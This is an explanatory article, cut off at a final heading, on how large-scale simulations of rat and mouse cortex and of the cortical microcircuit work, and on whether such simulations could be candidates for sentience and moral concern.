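# Could today's large-scale simulations of mammalian brains have welfare?

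## What is a large-scale brain simulation, and what would make one matter morally?

A large-scale brain simulation is a computer program that calculates, moment by moment, the electrical activity of a large network of model nerve cells. Modellers base the wiring and cell properties on measurements of real brains where these exist, and estimate the rest. Since 2005 researchers have simulated pieces of rat cortex, areas of macaque and human cortex, and networks with as many cells as a human brain. They use the models to test ideas about how brain circuits work and how disorders such as epilepsy spread through them.

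In November 2025 American and Japanese researchers reported that they had simulated the whole mouse cortex, almost ten million cells, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The Allen Institute, in *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025), called the result a "virtual copy of a whole mouse cortex". Living mice have legal protection in research. In the UK and many other countries, as the philosopher Jonathan Birch notes in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), scientists must explain and justify experiments on sentient animals to independent reviewers before they begin. Nobody has to get such a review before simulating a seizure in a model cortex. Whether the model deserves any of the concern that the mouse gets depends on whether it shares the features that make a mouse able to suffer.

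### Neurons, synapses and cortex

Most neurons, or nerve cells, have branches called dendrites that collect signals and one long fibre, the axon, that sends them on. A neuron holds a voltage across its membrane, which it controls by letting electrically charged atoms pass through protein pores called ion channels. Incoming signals push this voltage up or down. If the voltage rises past a threshold, it shoots up and falls back within about a millisecond. This pulse, called a spike, travels along the axon to the synapses, the contacts with other neurons, where it usually triggers the release of a chemical that raises or lowers the next cell's voltage. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, a process called plasticity, which most neuroscientists regard as the basis of learning. Other chemicals called neuromodulators, such as dopamine and acetylcholine, change how whole populations of neurons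 respond.

The cortex is the sheet of tissue that forms the outer surface of a mammal's brain. Most of it has six layers, which differ in their cell types and connections. A cortical column, or microcircuit, is a small cylinder of tissue that runs through all the layers and contains tens of thousands of neurons. Many modellers use it as their building block. A cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, according to a survey of the field, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Anton Arkhipov, an Allen Institute researcher who worked on the mouse model, told GeekWire (2025) that the mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, about 10 million of them in the cortex.

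### How much detail a model keeps

No simulation includes everything that happens in a neuron, and models differ greatly in what they leave out. One can order them from coarse to fine.

Mean-field models are the least detailed. They do not represent individual neurons, so they keep no record of which neuron fired or when. Instead, they describe a population of thousands of similar cells by a few averages, such as how often the cells fire and how much recent firing has made them less responsive. A "transfer function" gives the firing rate of a typical cell for any given input, and equations link the populations to each other. These models can still preserve some biological detail. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) reviews a family of mean-field models in which changing the action of a synaptic receptor, as an anaesthetic does,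 can move the simulated brain from a wake-like to a sleep-like state. Researchers also check these models against networks of individually simulated neurons. *A class of mean-field models to bridge molecular to brain scales* (2026) reports such checks for models of the hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, both at rest and in response to a stimulus.

Point neurons come next. Here every neuron has its own place in the program, but no shape. The commonest version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which has a single equation:

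τ · dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R · I(t)

V is the cell's voltage, V_rest is the voltage it returns to without input, I(t) is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ is a time constant that sets how fast the voltage leaks away. When V reaches the threshold, the program records a spike, resets V and sends a pulse to the connected cells. Zanichelli and colleagues collect estimates that this takes as few as 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per neuron per simulated millisecond, which explains why the largest networks use this model. The model omits ion channels and dendrites, and the plain version cannot fire in bursts as many real neurons do, but a popular variant with a second equation, the Izhikevich model, can.

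A biophysical neuron has a shape. The modeller cuts the dendrites and axon into many short compartments and gives each its own voltage:

C · dV/dt = I_neighbours + I_synapses − Σ g_k · (V − E_k)

C is the compartment's capacity to hold charge. The first two terms are the currents from adjoining compartments and from synapses. The sum runs over the types of ion channel. For each type k, g_k measures how open the channels are, which depends on the voltage, and E_k is the voltage at which current through them stops. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out the channel equations in 1952 from experiments on the giant axon of the squid. In a model of this kind, where a signal arrives on the dendrite matters, and spikes emerge from the channels instead of from a rule written by the programmer. The mouse-cortex model is of this kind, with hundreds of compartments per neuron. Models of this kind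 still leave out most of the chemistry inside the cell.

Molecular models would add the concentrations of metabolites and proteins, the activity of genes, and at the extreme the position of every molecule. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a widely used roadmap from the University of Oxford, lists eleven levels of detail. Mean-field models are at roughly the third level, point neurons the fourth and biophysical neurons the fifth. No simulation of a mammalian cortex runs at the molecular levels.

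How detailed a simulation must be depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that small-scale physics does not disturb the larger pattern. One can predict what a computer will do from its logic operations without tracking the currents in its circuits, but one cannot ignore the small scales in a turbulent fluid. Nobody knows at which scale, if any, the brain has this kind of separation. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants thought that levels four to six would be enough to reproduce a brain's function, while two suspected that a model would have to include the arrangement of protein complexes. The participants were a small group of enthusiasts, and they were asked about function, but the detail needed to reproduce behaviour might not be enough for experience.

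The ladder also measures only one kind of realism. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models separately on the accuracy of their wiring, the share of the brain's neurons they include, the variety of cell types, plasticity, neuromodulation and resolution in time. A model can do well on one and badly on the rest. Arkhipov told GeekWire that the mouse-cortex model, despite its detailed neurons, lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and very detailed sensory input. He warned that running a model at this scale does not prove that it is correct or complete.

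### Simulation and emulation

The phrase "virtual copy" suggests that the program reproduces a particular mouse's brain. Such a program would be an emulation, a term Sandberg and Bostrom define formally. Suppose a system produces outputs as its state x changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(input, x(t)). A program simulates the system if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs and starting state. It emulates the system only if its internal rule also matches f. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no model could track one exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done.

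Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if it were asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one, because nothing inside it corresponds to the memory in the writer's brain.

Neuroscientists use "simulation" more loosely, for any program that calculates the activity of a network of model neurons over time, whether or not it matches the output of a particular brain. The mouse-cortex model and every other large model of mammalian cortex are simulations in this sense. No emulation of a mammal's brain exists, partly because nobody has a complete wiring diagram of one. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have mapped densely, synapse by synapse, is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole, and they have fully checked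 only about 2% of its neurons for errors. Modellers therefore connect most of their neurons by statistical rules, so the network resembles mouse cortex in general rather than the cortex of a particular mouse.

Specialists have not settled on a threshold for brain emulation. In their full report, Zanichelli and colleagues require neurons with compartments and count a model as "whole brain" if it has at least 90% of the neurons. The report's website, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), accepts point neurons but sets the share at 95%. Both definitions require an accurate map of the synapses, which existing models of mammalian cortex lack.

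These models might still matter morally, because a being need not be a copy of another to suffer. If a program had whatever feature of mouse brain organisation produces pain, it could feel pain even if its wiring matched no individual mouse.

### Sentience and the idea of a candidate

Sentience, as Birch defines it and as people who work on animal welfare mostly use the word, is the capacity for experiences with valence, meaning experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them. A system has experiences if there is something it is like to be that system. Birch mentions a speculation by the biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka that the earliest nervous systems had only a contentless "white noise" of feeling. A creature like that would be conscious, but it would be sentient only if the noise felt pleasant or unpleasant. Sentience does not require intelligence, language or a sense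 of self.

A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. Not everyone agrees that mice are moral patients. Immanuel Kant, for example, held that cruelty to animals is wrong because it violates a duty we owe to ourselves. Some philosophers, however, extend moral standing even to things that feel nothing. The most widely accepted reason for giving weight to a being's interests is that it can suffer, and this is the reason that matters for a simulated cortex, which has no social ties and no life to lose in the ordinary sense.

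Nobody can prove sentience in a mouse, let alone in a program, so Birch proposes a lower, more practical standard. A system is a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions affecting the system, and is rich enough for people to identify what might harm the system and design precautions. A system that meets this standard is a candidate moral patient, even without proof that it can feel. A system that falls short is an "investigation priority" if further research might plausibly promote it to a sentience candidate and human activity already affects it. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), Birch recommends replacing the question "Is it sentient?" with the question of which of these labels, if either, applies.

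Birch's standard does not require proof of sentience, or even that sentience be likely. All adult vertebrates meet it, as do adult insects and octopuses. Birch classes the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, as an investigation priority instead.

The standard also requires much more than bare possibility. Birch rejects "inability to conclusively rule out" as a test because our theories of sentience are so immature that it would exclude nothing, not even a severed spinal cord. A system can fail Birch's standard in two ways. There may be good evidence that it lacks anything like the brain structures that are necessary according to credible theories, as with a brain-dead patient. Or there may be almost no evidence either way, in which case Birch wants more research rather than a guess. A present-day simulation might fail in either way, but only the first gives a reason to stop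 worrying.

Birch thinks that if somebody built a complete neuron-by-neuron emulation of a mouse, let it move about in a virtual or real environment, and saw the behaviour that leads us to regard real mice as sentient, we would have to treat the emulation as a candidate for sentience too. That argument rests on behaviour, which a simulated sheet of cortex with no body lacks, so the case for or against its sentience has to rest on its internal processes.

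### Four questions to ask of a simulation

**Does it have the organisation that consciousness needs?** What neurons do together seems to matter far more than how many there are. The human cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons and the cortex only 16 billion, yet people born without a cerebellum can develop normal minds apart from poor motor control. Scientists disagree about which structures are essential. Birch thinks we should take seriously a range of views, from those that require parts of the prefrontal cortex found only in primates to those on which the midbrain, deep below the cortex, can be enough. A model of the cortex alone might be a plausible candidate for consciousness on some of these views and be ruled out by others.

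**Can a digital computer have experience at all?** A program might reproduce the right organisation and still feel nothing, just as simulating a storm doesn't make the computer wet. Functionalists hold that the right pattern of causes and effects is enough for experience, whatever carries it out. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that replacing a person's neurons one by one with computer chips would leave the person's experience unchanged. *Duplicating the Brain* explains the critics' reply that a machine would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers, not merely simulate them. This dispute applies to every program, so adding neurons to a model, or compartments to its neurons, would not settle it.

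A system could be conscious without feeling good or bad, so whether a simulation has such feelings is a separate question from whether it is conscious. Spikes in a model of the cortical area for touch are not pain merely because similar spikes accompany pain in a rat. In an animal, those spikes belong to a larger system that includes a body that can be harmed, neuromodulators that signal reward and threat, and behaviour that avoids injury. Whether the model could feel pain depends on how much of that system it includes and how much of it pain requires.

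Brain simulations take a lot of computing and are mostly short. Bossard and colleagues cite a model of one human cerebral hemisphere that needs around 200 core-hours for 10 seconds of activity, and a detailed model of rat cortex that takes about six days on 120 processors to cover 10 minutes. Brevity alone does not rule out feeling. Birch allows that experiences could occur wholly in the moment, with no memory and no lasting self, and ten seconds of agony would be bad for whoever felt it. But there has to be a subject, meaning some unified process to which the feeling belongs, rather than just many cells firing in response to random input.

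## What is in the Blue Brain Project's models of rat cortex?

The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss research programme that ran from 2005 to the end of 2024, produced some of the most detailed simulations of mammalian cortex. Its model neurons are biophysical, with up to 13 kinds of ion channel. If biological detail alone could make a simulation a candidate for moral concern, these models would be stronger candidates than networks of point neurons many times their size. But the simulated tissue is inactive without artificial input, so the source of its activity also matters.

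### From one column to a whole region

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, founded and directed the Blue Brain Project, and the Swiss government funded it. Its first goal was to simulate a single column of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons. Ten years into the project, *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) described its best-known model. It is a model of a 0.29 cubic millimetre block from the part of a two-week-old rat's cortex that handles touch on the hind limb, and it contains about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses.

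The project has since replaced that model with one about 140 times larger. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, by Isbister, Ecker, Pokorny and colleagues, describes the new model, which covers the rat's primary somatosensory cortex, the main cortical area for touch, except for the part that serves the whiskers. It has 4.2 million neurons in eight subregions and 13.2 billion synapses, of which 9.1 billion connect nearby neurons and 4.1 billion connect neurons further apart.

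The project closed at the end of 2024. According to the Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, "mission accomplished" meant overcoming most of the obstacles to building model mouse brains semi-automatically, a claim more about tools than about any finished brain. The project made its rat models public in 2024, along with over 5,000 traced neurons and more than 100,000 electrical recordings, so outside researchers can still run the models and build on them. A non-profit foundation now carries on the work. Its Open Brain Institute launched in March 2025, according to Walder Wyss (2025), the law firm that helped establish the foundation.

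### Building the tissue

For the 2015 model, the team recorded from and stained more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain. Of these, 2,052 stained well enough for experts to classify them by shape, and the team traced 1,009 in three dimensions. They distinguished 55 types by shape, including pyramidal cells, which excite other neurons, and several kinds of basket cell, which inhibit them. Slicing cuts off branches, so a program regrew the missing ends. It then made variants of each cell by slightly altering the angles and lengths of its branches.

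The new model's 4.2 million neurons are based on 1,017 traced cells, or about 4,000 model neurons per traced cell. The model simulates 140 times as much tissue as its predecessor but uses hardly any more traced cells.

Neurons of the same shape can fire differently. The team injected steps of current into more than 3,900 neurons and sorted the responses into 11 patterns. Some cells fire steadily, some stutter, and some start with a burst. Combining shapes with firing patterns gave 207 types of neuron in 2015 and 208 in the new model.

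The modellers then added ion channels. Nobody can measure the density of every channel on every branch of a cell, so they used an optimisation program to search for densities that made the model cell's spikes match the recorded cell's in height, width and frequency. They tested each candidate with stimuli they had not used in the fitting, and in 2015 they kept about 40% of the candidates. They placed the accepted neurons in the layers according to cell counts, with roughly 87 excitatory cells to every 13 inhibitory ones.

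The modellers placed the synapses by rule. A program found every spot where one cell's axon passes close enough to another's dendrite to form a synapse. The 2015 column had about 636 million such touches, far more than the number of synapses in real tissue. If every touch became a synapse, some types of cell would connect to nearly all of their neighbours, which real ones do not. The program therefore pruned the touches in three steps:

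1. It deleted a random share of all touches.
2. It deleted connections that consisted of too few touches, because real connected pairs usually share several synapses.
3. It deleted further connections at random until the spacing of synapses along the axons matched measurements.

About 36.5 million synapses remained, or one touch in seventeen.

Electron microscopy of mouse cortex later showed that some inhibitory cells connect selectively. One class, for example, connects mostly on or near the cell bodies of its targets. The rule of pruning touches without regard to cell type cannot produce this pattern, so Isbister and colleagues built a second version of their wiring that includes this selectivity. They had to retune the input to keep the firing rates realistic. In this version, the response to a simulated touch was stronger in the upper layers, slightly weaker in the deep ones, and slower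 in all of them. They still use the older wiring as their baseline because the mouse data conflict with some of their rat measurements.

The last step is validation, in which the team compares the model with measurements. In the new model, the average sizes of synaptic responses closely match laboratory values (a correlation of 0.99 across 27 comparisons), while the variability of the responses matches less well (0.63 across ten). However, recordings from connected pairs of neurons are so scarce that the team checked the synapses against the same data they had used to set the synapses' parameters, so the 0.99 correlation mainly shows that the fitting worked. They also filled gaps in the rat data with measurements from mice, adult animals and neighbouring areas. They point out that all 19 comparable models of rodent cortex in a recent review mix their sources in some similar way.

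### One synaptic input, step by step

The 2015 model ran on an extended version of NEURON, a standard program for simulating nerve cells. For each compartment of each neuron, a program of this kind solves the equation for a biophysical neuron given earlier. With its terms written out, it has the following form:

C · dV/dt = Σ_j (V_j − V)/R_j − Σ_k G_k · m_k^p · h_k^q · (V − E_k) − Σ_s g_s · (V − E_s)

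V (voltage), C (capacity to hold charge) and E_k (the voltage at which a channel's current stops) mean the same as before, and t is time. The first sum is over the neighbouring compartments. V_j is the voltage of neighbour j, and R_j is the electrical resistance between that neighbour and the compartment.

The second sum splits the earlier channel term g_k into its parts. G_k is the conductance that channel type k would have if all its channels in the compartment were open. The gating variables m_k and h_k, which lie between 0 and 1, describe the channel's opening and inactivation gates. The exponents p and q are the numbers of each kind of gate, so m_k^p · h_k^q is the share of channels that are open. Each gating variable follows a rule such as dm/dt = (m_∞ − m)/τ_m, where m_∞ is the value m would settle at if the voltage stayed constant and τ_m sets how fast it gets there. Both m_∞ and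 τ_m depend on the voltage, so a rise in voltage can open channels that raise it further, producing a spike. The optimisation described above chooses the values of G_k.

The third sum is over the synapses on the compartment. The conductance of synapse s, g_s, is zero until a signal arrives. E_s is about 0 millivolts for an excitatory synapse and about −80 for an inhibitory one.

Suppose one pyramidal cell fires and its axon touches a second cell's dendrite 300 micrometres away. The 2015 model simulates the voltage only in the first stretch of the axon, where spikes start, and then sends each spike on with a delay. At the model's speed of 0.3 metres per second, the signal arrives after one millisecond. Whether the synapse then releases its chemical is random, since real synapses often fail to. If it does, g_s rises within a fraction of a millisecond to a peak that averages 0.85 nanosiemens,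 equivalent to about 150 open fast AMPA receptors and 20 open slower NMDA receptors.

If the dendrite is at −70 millivolts, the current at the peak is 0.85 × 70, or about 60 picoamperes. In a compartment with a capacitance of 1 picofarad, roughly a thin piece of dendrite 30 micrometres long, this current would raise the voltage by 60 millivolts in a millisecond if all the charge stayed there. But charge also flows into the neighbouring compartments, as the first sum in the equation describes. With a resistance of 40 megaohms to each neighbour, a difference of 1 millivolt drives 25 picoamperes into each, so the two together carry off most of the current from the synapse. The voltage therefore rises by a few millivolts along the whole stretch of dendrite.

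The signal shrinks on its way to the cell body, falling to 37% of its previous size every 174 micrometres along the long upper dendrites of the 2015 model. A rise of 4 millivolts that starts 350 micrometres from the cell body arrives as about half a millivolt. A neuron's voltage typically has to rise by 15 or 20 millivolts for it to fire, so it needs dozens of such inputs at nearly the same time. The program repeats these calculations for every compartment and synapse many times per simulated millisecond.

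### Standing in for the rest of the brain

When Isbister and colleagues first ran their network, it produced no activity. Neurons in a small block of cortex get most of their excitation from outside it. In the 2015 model, cells inside the tissue supplied only about 20% of the synapses it should contain. For the new model, the team estimates that missing synapses outnumber those present by about two to one in the whole region, and by about seven to one in the seven-column block they used for most of their experiments.

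In 2015 the modellers made up for this with a steady current into each cell body. The new model instead has a fluctuating conductance g, which acts like one more excitatory synapse on the cell body:

dg/dt = −(g − g_0)/τ + σ · √(2/τ) · χ(t)

g_0 is the average conductance, σ is the typical size of the fluctuations around it, τ sets how quickly g drifts back to the average, and χ(t) is random noise. Every neuron gets its own noise, independent of everybody else's.

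When this drive had the same setting for all neurons, some populations fired too fast while others stayed silent, or the whole network fired at once. The team therefore sorted the neurons into nine populations by layer and by whether they excite or inhibit, and adjusted the drive to each until it reached a target firing rate. The targets were a fixed fraction of the rates recorded in living rats, because electrodes pick up the most active cells most easily and so exaggerate the average rate. The first calibration took five rounds of ten simulations, each 6.5 seconds long. Populations with more missing synapses needed more drive, which suggests that the noise stands in for real input that the model lacks.

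It replaces the missing input in amount but not in content. In an animal, signals from elsewhere in the brain carry expectations, memories and information from other senses, and they reach many cells in coordinated patterns. A reviewer of the paper pointed out the lack of coordination. The team agreed that this was a weakness and predicted that correlated input would make the activity more synchronised.

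The connections between neurons also contribute to the activity. When the team disconnected the neurons from each other but left the noise on, firing rates generally dropped, and more so in the deep layers than near the surface. Activity in the deep layers thus depends more on the circuit, and less on the noise, than activity in the upper layers.

### Calcium, drive and bursting

Activity also depends on the concentration of calcium in the fluid around the cells, because calcium makes synapses release their chemical more reliably. The concentration is about 1 millimolar in a living brain, but experimenters usually keep slices of brain tissue at 2. Markram and colleagues found that at 2 millimolar, bursts of firing swept through their simulated slice about once a second, while at 1 millimolar the neurons fired irregularly and out of step. The switch came at a sharp threshold, between 1.23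 and 1.31 millimolar depending on which of five rats the tissue measurements came from. The team then recorded from real slices at high and low calcium and saw the same change. This is better evidence for the model than agreement with the data used to build it.

The new model can also produce bursts, which the team defines as "highly synchronous all or nothing events". The seven-column block burst only at the setting with the most calcium, the least variable drive and firing rates at 100% of the recorded values. The whole region burst at lower rates. The team set its target rates at 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30% of the recorded values, and at 30% the entire network burst.

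A reviewer of *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* remarked that one could also call the model's bursts "epileptic-like activity". The reviewer thought the higher firing rates were more realistic, which would mean that the model seizes under normal conditions. The authors replied that true rates are probably only 10 to 30% of those measured with electrodes, and that their own study with simulated electrodes gave a figure of about 30%. They added that the bursts may be characteristic of epilepsy and that researchers can use the model to study them, though this was not their aim.

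This reply answers only part of the objection. The authors estimate that living cortex runs at around the level where their whole-region model starts to burst. At the highest stable setting, the model's busiest areas reached 30 to 35% of the recorded rates, so it gets close to that level. The authors interpret the limit as a prediction that this part of cortex cannot fire faster without bursting, but the model could equally lack something that keeps real cortex stable. Either way, whether a burst could feel like anything depends on much more than its resemblance to a seizure.

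### Which experiments the model reproduces

Isbister and colleagues recreated five published experiments on rodents. They used two to find realistic settings, then ran the other three with one of those settings, without changing it.

**Whisker touch.** The modellers calibrated the model against two experiments by other laboratories, which had recorded the cortex's response to the flick of a single whisker in anaesthetised rats and to active whisker touches in awake mice. To simulate these stimuli, they activated 5, 10 or 15% of the fibres that run into the central column from the thalamus, the brain's relay station for the senses, with spike times drawn from real recordings. They repeated each stimulus ten times at one-second intervals. For the whisker flick, 21 of 72 combinations of settings passed the tests for the timing and decay of the response. The model matched the anaesthetised recordings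 best with lower firing rates and less noise, and the awake recordings best with more of both, so the difference between the two states in this model amounts to a different setting of the external drive.

In living mice, Varani and colleagues had used light to silence cells in layer 4, the main entry point for touch signals, while a whisker was held to one side for half a second. The responses of cells in the layers above shrank. The modellers got the same result when they silenced 95% of the layer 4 excitatory cells in a simulated block of 210,000 neurons. They then cut only the connections from layer 4 to the layers above, which experimenters cannot do in an animal. The responses shrank by nearly as much, which suggests that those direct connections are responsible for the effect.

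Shapiro and colleagues showed mice moving stripes of varying contrast while using light to excite one class of inhibitory neuron. In the simulation, one column received an equivalent pattern at five contrast levels, and 228 pyramidal cells and 259 of the inhibitory cells showed clear contrast tuning. As in the mice, exciting the inhibitory cells lowered the pyramidal cells' response curves. Unlike the original study, the simulation had no tuned cells of a second inhibitory class.

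Prince and colleagues sent a two-state signal into slices of mouse cortex by stimulating ten pyramidal cells, and could read it from the firing of nearby inhibitory neurons. In the Blue Brain team's simulation, under conditions closer to a living brain, the signal was almost undetectable with ten cells but became clear as the team stimulated more, up to 1,000. The team regards this as a prediction for living animals, because a living brain is noisier than a slice.

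These are substantial tests of how the circuit responds in the first fractions of a second after a stimulus. They are weaker tests of this particular piece of cortex, because the whisker data come from the one part of the touch area that the model leaves out, and the contrast data come from the visual cortex. The reviewer also objected that nearly all of the results concern one or a few columns, and that none of the simulations resembles an animal doing a task or perceiving something that matters to it.

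The whole-region runs showed activity spreading between distant areas, which a single column cannot show. A simulated touch to the forelimb area set off a local response and, 60 to 100 milliseconds later, weaker responses in distant areas. In the main downstream area, the activity stayed in the deepest layer. The authors know of no animal data that confirm this pattern.

### Running time and what is missing

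The six-day run that Bossard and colleagues cite simulated ten minutes of activity, so each simulated second took over 14 minutes to compute (a real-time factor of about 860). Most published runs cover much less activity. Isbister and colleagues simulated 50 seconds to measure firing rates, and 40 seconds at a time to calibrate the contrast experiment. Markram and colleagues, though, ran one column for 800 seconds to see which cells fire in step with the rest of the population.

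In a standard run, the synapses weaken with use and recover within a second or so, but they have no lasting plasticity, so the network cannot learn. Researchers have studied lasting plasticity with the new model in separate work. The synapses act through AMPA, NMDA and GABA receptors, which produce fast and moderately slow excitation and inhibition. Markram and colleagues reported that their model omitted neuromodulation, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), blood vessels, and the direct electrical contacts between some neurons. The new model still lacks glia and the electrical contacts.

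The rest of the brain is missing too. The thalamus appears only as a bundle of incoming fibres. In a rat, the deepest layer of the cortex sends signals back to the thalamus and so affects what arrives next. In the model, the experimenters fix the time course of every stimulus before the run begins, so the network cannot change it. The simulated cortex processes touch, but it has no body, so it cannot produce behaviour such as leaning into a stroke or pulling a paw away from a pin.

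## How do the simulations of whole mouse cortex and of macaque and human cortical areas work?

The Blue Brain models don't extend beyond one cortical area, but a living cortex consists of many areas that constantly exchange signals. Several theories of consciousness give this exchange a central role, so a simulation that includes it might be a stronger candidate for moral concern. Two research groups have built such simulations. An American and Japanese team simulated the whole mouse cortex with biophysical neurons. A group centred on the Jülich Research Centre in Germany modelled macaque and human cortex with point neurons. Its models include only a small sample of each area but give every neuron a realistic number of synapses.

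### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented the mouse model at SC25, a supercomputing conference. It has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions of cortex. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a paper about another simulation platform, IBM's C2 program had already run a mouse-scale network of 8 million neurons with 6,300 synapses each. IBM used point neurons, while the SC25 model uses biophysical ones.

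The neurons come from the Allen Cell Types Database, which contains electrical recordings from single cells and tracings of their shapes. As in the Blue Brain Project, an optimisation program adjusts each model cell's ion channels until the cell fires like the recorded one. The Japanese version of the announcement, the University of Electro-Communications' *世界で最も精緻な仮想脳シミュレーションの一つが脳研究のあり方を変えようとする* (2025), mentions 15 types of ion channel and a calcium concentration that changes as current flows through the cell.

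The placement of these channels matters more than their number. According to Neulite's *Publication*, a web page by the developers of the program that ran the model, the whole-cortex run used "perisomatic" neurons. Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations* explains that such a neuron has the branches of a real cell, but its main ion channels sit around the cell body, and a simplified artificial axon replaces the real one. In the outer dendrites, the biophysical equation therefore loses its gating variables:

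C · dV/dt = Σ_j (V_j − V)/R_j − G_leak · (V − E_leak) − Σ_s g_s · (V − E_s)

The symbols mean the same as in the Blue Brain equation, except that a constant leak, G_leak, replaces the sum over ion channels. A dendrite modelled this way can transmit a signal and weaken it, but cannot amplify it. Real dendrites contain ion channels and can fire local spikes. *DendroTweaks, an interactive approach for unraveling dendritic dynamics*, a paper on modelling tools, criticises network models that treat dendrites as passive cables, including an earlier Allen Institute model of mouse visual cortex, for greatly underestimating dendrites' computing power.

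The synapses are simple too. In the public version of Neulite, every synapse follows the same rule after a spike arrives:

g_s(t) = w · N · (e^(−t/τ_2) − e^(−t/τ_1))

Here t is the time since the spike arrived, τ_1 sets how fast the conductance rises, and τ_2 sets how fast it falls. w is the synapse's strength, and the constant N scales the peak to equal w. Because w never changes, the tenth spike in a row has the same effect as the first. The Blue Brain synapses, by contrast, sometimes fail and weaken with use. Neulite's developers describe the public version as a minimal implementation aimed at Fugaku, so the record run may have differed from it in some details.

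The wiring between regions comes from the Allen Connectivity Atlas. Researchers made the atlas by injecting a tracer at one spot in a mouse's brain, imaging where the labelled axons went, and repeating this at other spots in other mice. The atlas shows which regions connect and how strongly, averaged over many animals, but not which cell contacts which. The modellers set those contacts using rules for each pair of cell populations. In the public version, the program also places each synapse at a random point on the receiving cell's branches.

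The model has about 2,900 synapses per neuron (26 billion synapses divided by 9 million neurons), fewer than living mouse cortex. The best available count for living cortex comes from MICrONS, which mapped a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex with electron microscopes. According to Nature Asia's *神経科学:マウスの脳地図が構造と機能の関係性を明らかにする*, a Japanese summary of the project's papers, the cube contains about 84,000 neurons and 524 million synapses, or 6,200 per neuron. Using Zanichelli and colleagues' figure of 120,000 neurons instead gives about 4,400. The model therefore has roughly half to two thirds of the number in living cortex. Part of the gap is expected because the model leaves out the axons that reach the cortex from the thalamus and other deep structures.

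### What the mouse run produced

The model ran on 145,728 of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes, with about 62 neurons per node, or little more than one per processor core. Each simulated second took at most 32 seconds to compute, compared with more than 14 minutes for the Blue Brain run described earlier. Arkhipov told GeekWire that even much smaller models with this level of detail often run thousands of times slower than real time. Still, a minute of simulated activity would occupy nearly all of one of the world's fastest computers for about half an hour.

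The Allen Institute describes the activity in its video of the run as a "resting state". In a living mouse, this term means that the animal has no task, but its cortex still receives signals from its eyes, ears and whiskers and from the 60 million neurons in the rest of its brain. In the public version of Neulite, the only possible input is a constant current into the neurons. If the Fugaku run worked the same way, the input that kept its neurons firing varied even less than the random noise in the Blue Brain model.

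The institute's announcement covers speed and feasibility, and reports no comparison with recordings from living mice. Allen Institute's *Computational Modeling*, a guide to its models, calls the run a "proof-of-concept". Allen Institute's *Scientists recreated part of the mouse brain on a computer* (2020) describes a smaller model, with 230,000 cells, of part of the mouse visual system. Researchers showed the model movies and compared the electrical field it produced with fields recorded in live mice. They had to add feedback from a higher cortical area to get a better match. So signals between areas matter even for the activity of a single area, which is a good reason to build larger models. The result also suggests that the whole-cortex model would need similar checks before anyone could trust its activity.

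The model lacks detailed sensory input. It also lacks plasticity, so nothing that happens during a run can change how the network responds later. It has no neuromodulators, so it cannot shift between alertness and drowsiness or mark an event as rewarding. Arkhipov thinks that modellers could now try rough versions of the missing features, but that much better models would need far more data than exist. He expects a detailed model of an entire macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, to fit on Fugaku. But he told GeekWire that a working model would not necessarily be "complete or accurate".

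### The microcircuit behind the larger models

The macaque and human models both grew out of a much smaller model, which represents the cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface. Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann first described it in *The cell-type specific connectivity of the local cortical network explains prominent features* (2011) and published the final version in 2014. It has 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 300 million synapses, according to *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024). The neurons form eight populations, one excitatory and one inhibitory in each of four layers. Potjans and Diesmann combined a dozen experimental studies into a table of how likely a cell in one population is to connect to a cell in another. The program draws the connections at random according to the table.

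Earlier modellers often saved computing time by giving each neuron fewer synapses than a real one has. This changes how the network behaves, because a neuron with fewer inputs needs stronger ones to reach its threshold, and its neighbours then tend to fire in step with it. In *Constructive community race*, a review of work with the microcircuit, Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) call the 2014 model a breakthrough because it removed the uncertainty this caused. The whole-cortex mouse model has a low synapse count, which brings some of that uncertainty back.

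The microcircuit reproduces basic features of cortical activity. Cells fire irregularly and out of sync, and each population fires at a plausible rate. The network produces about 2.47 million spikes in ten simulated seconds, or 3.2 per neuron per second. When the model first appeared, simulating one second of activity took several minutes. Computer engineers adopted it as a standard test, and by 2023 a cluster of 35 reprogrammable chips was running it 20 times faster than real time.

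Researchers also found details they could remove to speed up the model. Replacing the individual synapse strengths with one average value per population left the standard measures of correlation unchanged. Some programs don't store the connections, but regenerate them from a random-number formula whenever a neuron fires. Senk and colleagues say that a mean-field theory, which has no individual neurons, can predict the populations' average rates and how much those rates fluctuate. Only the full simulation gives the complete spread of values across neurons. Still, which particular cells connect doesn't affect the features that modellers usually check, though it can matter greatly in an animal, since learning works by changing particular synapses.

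### Thirty-two areas of macaque cortex
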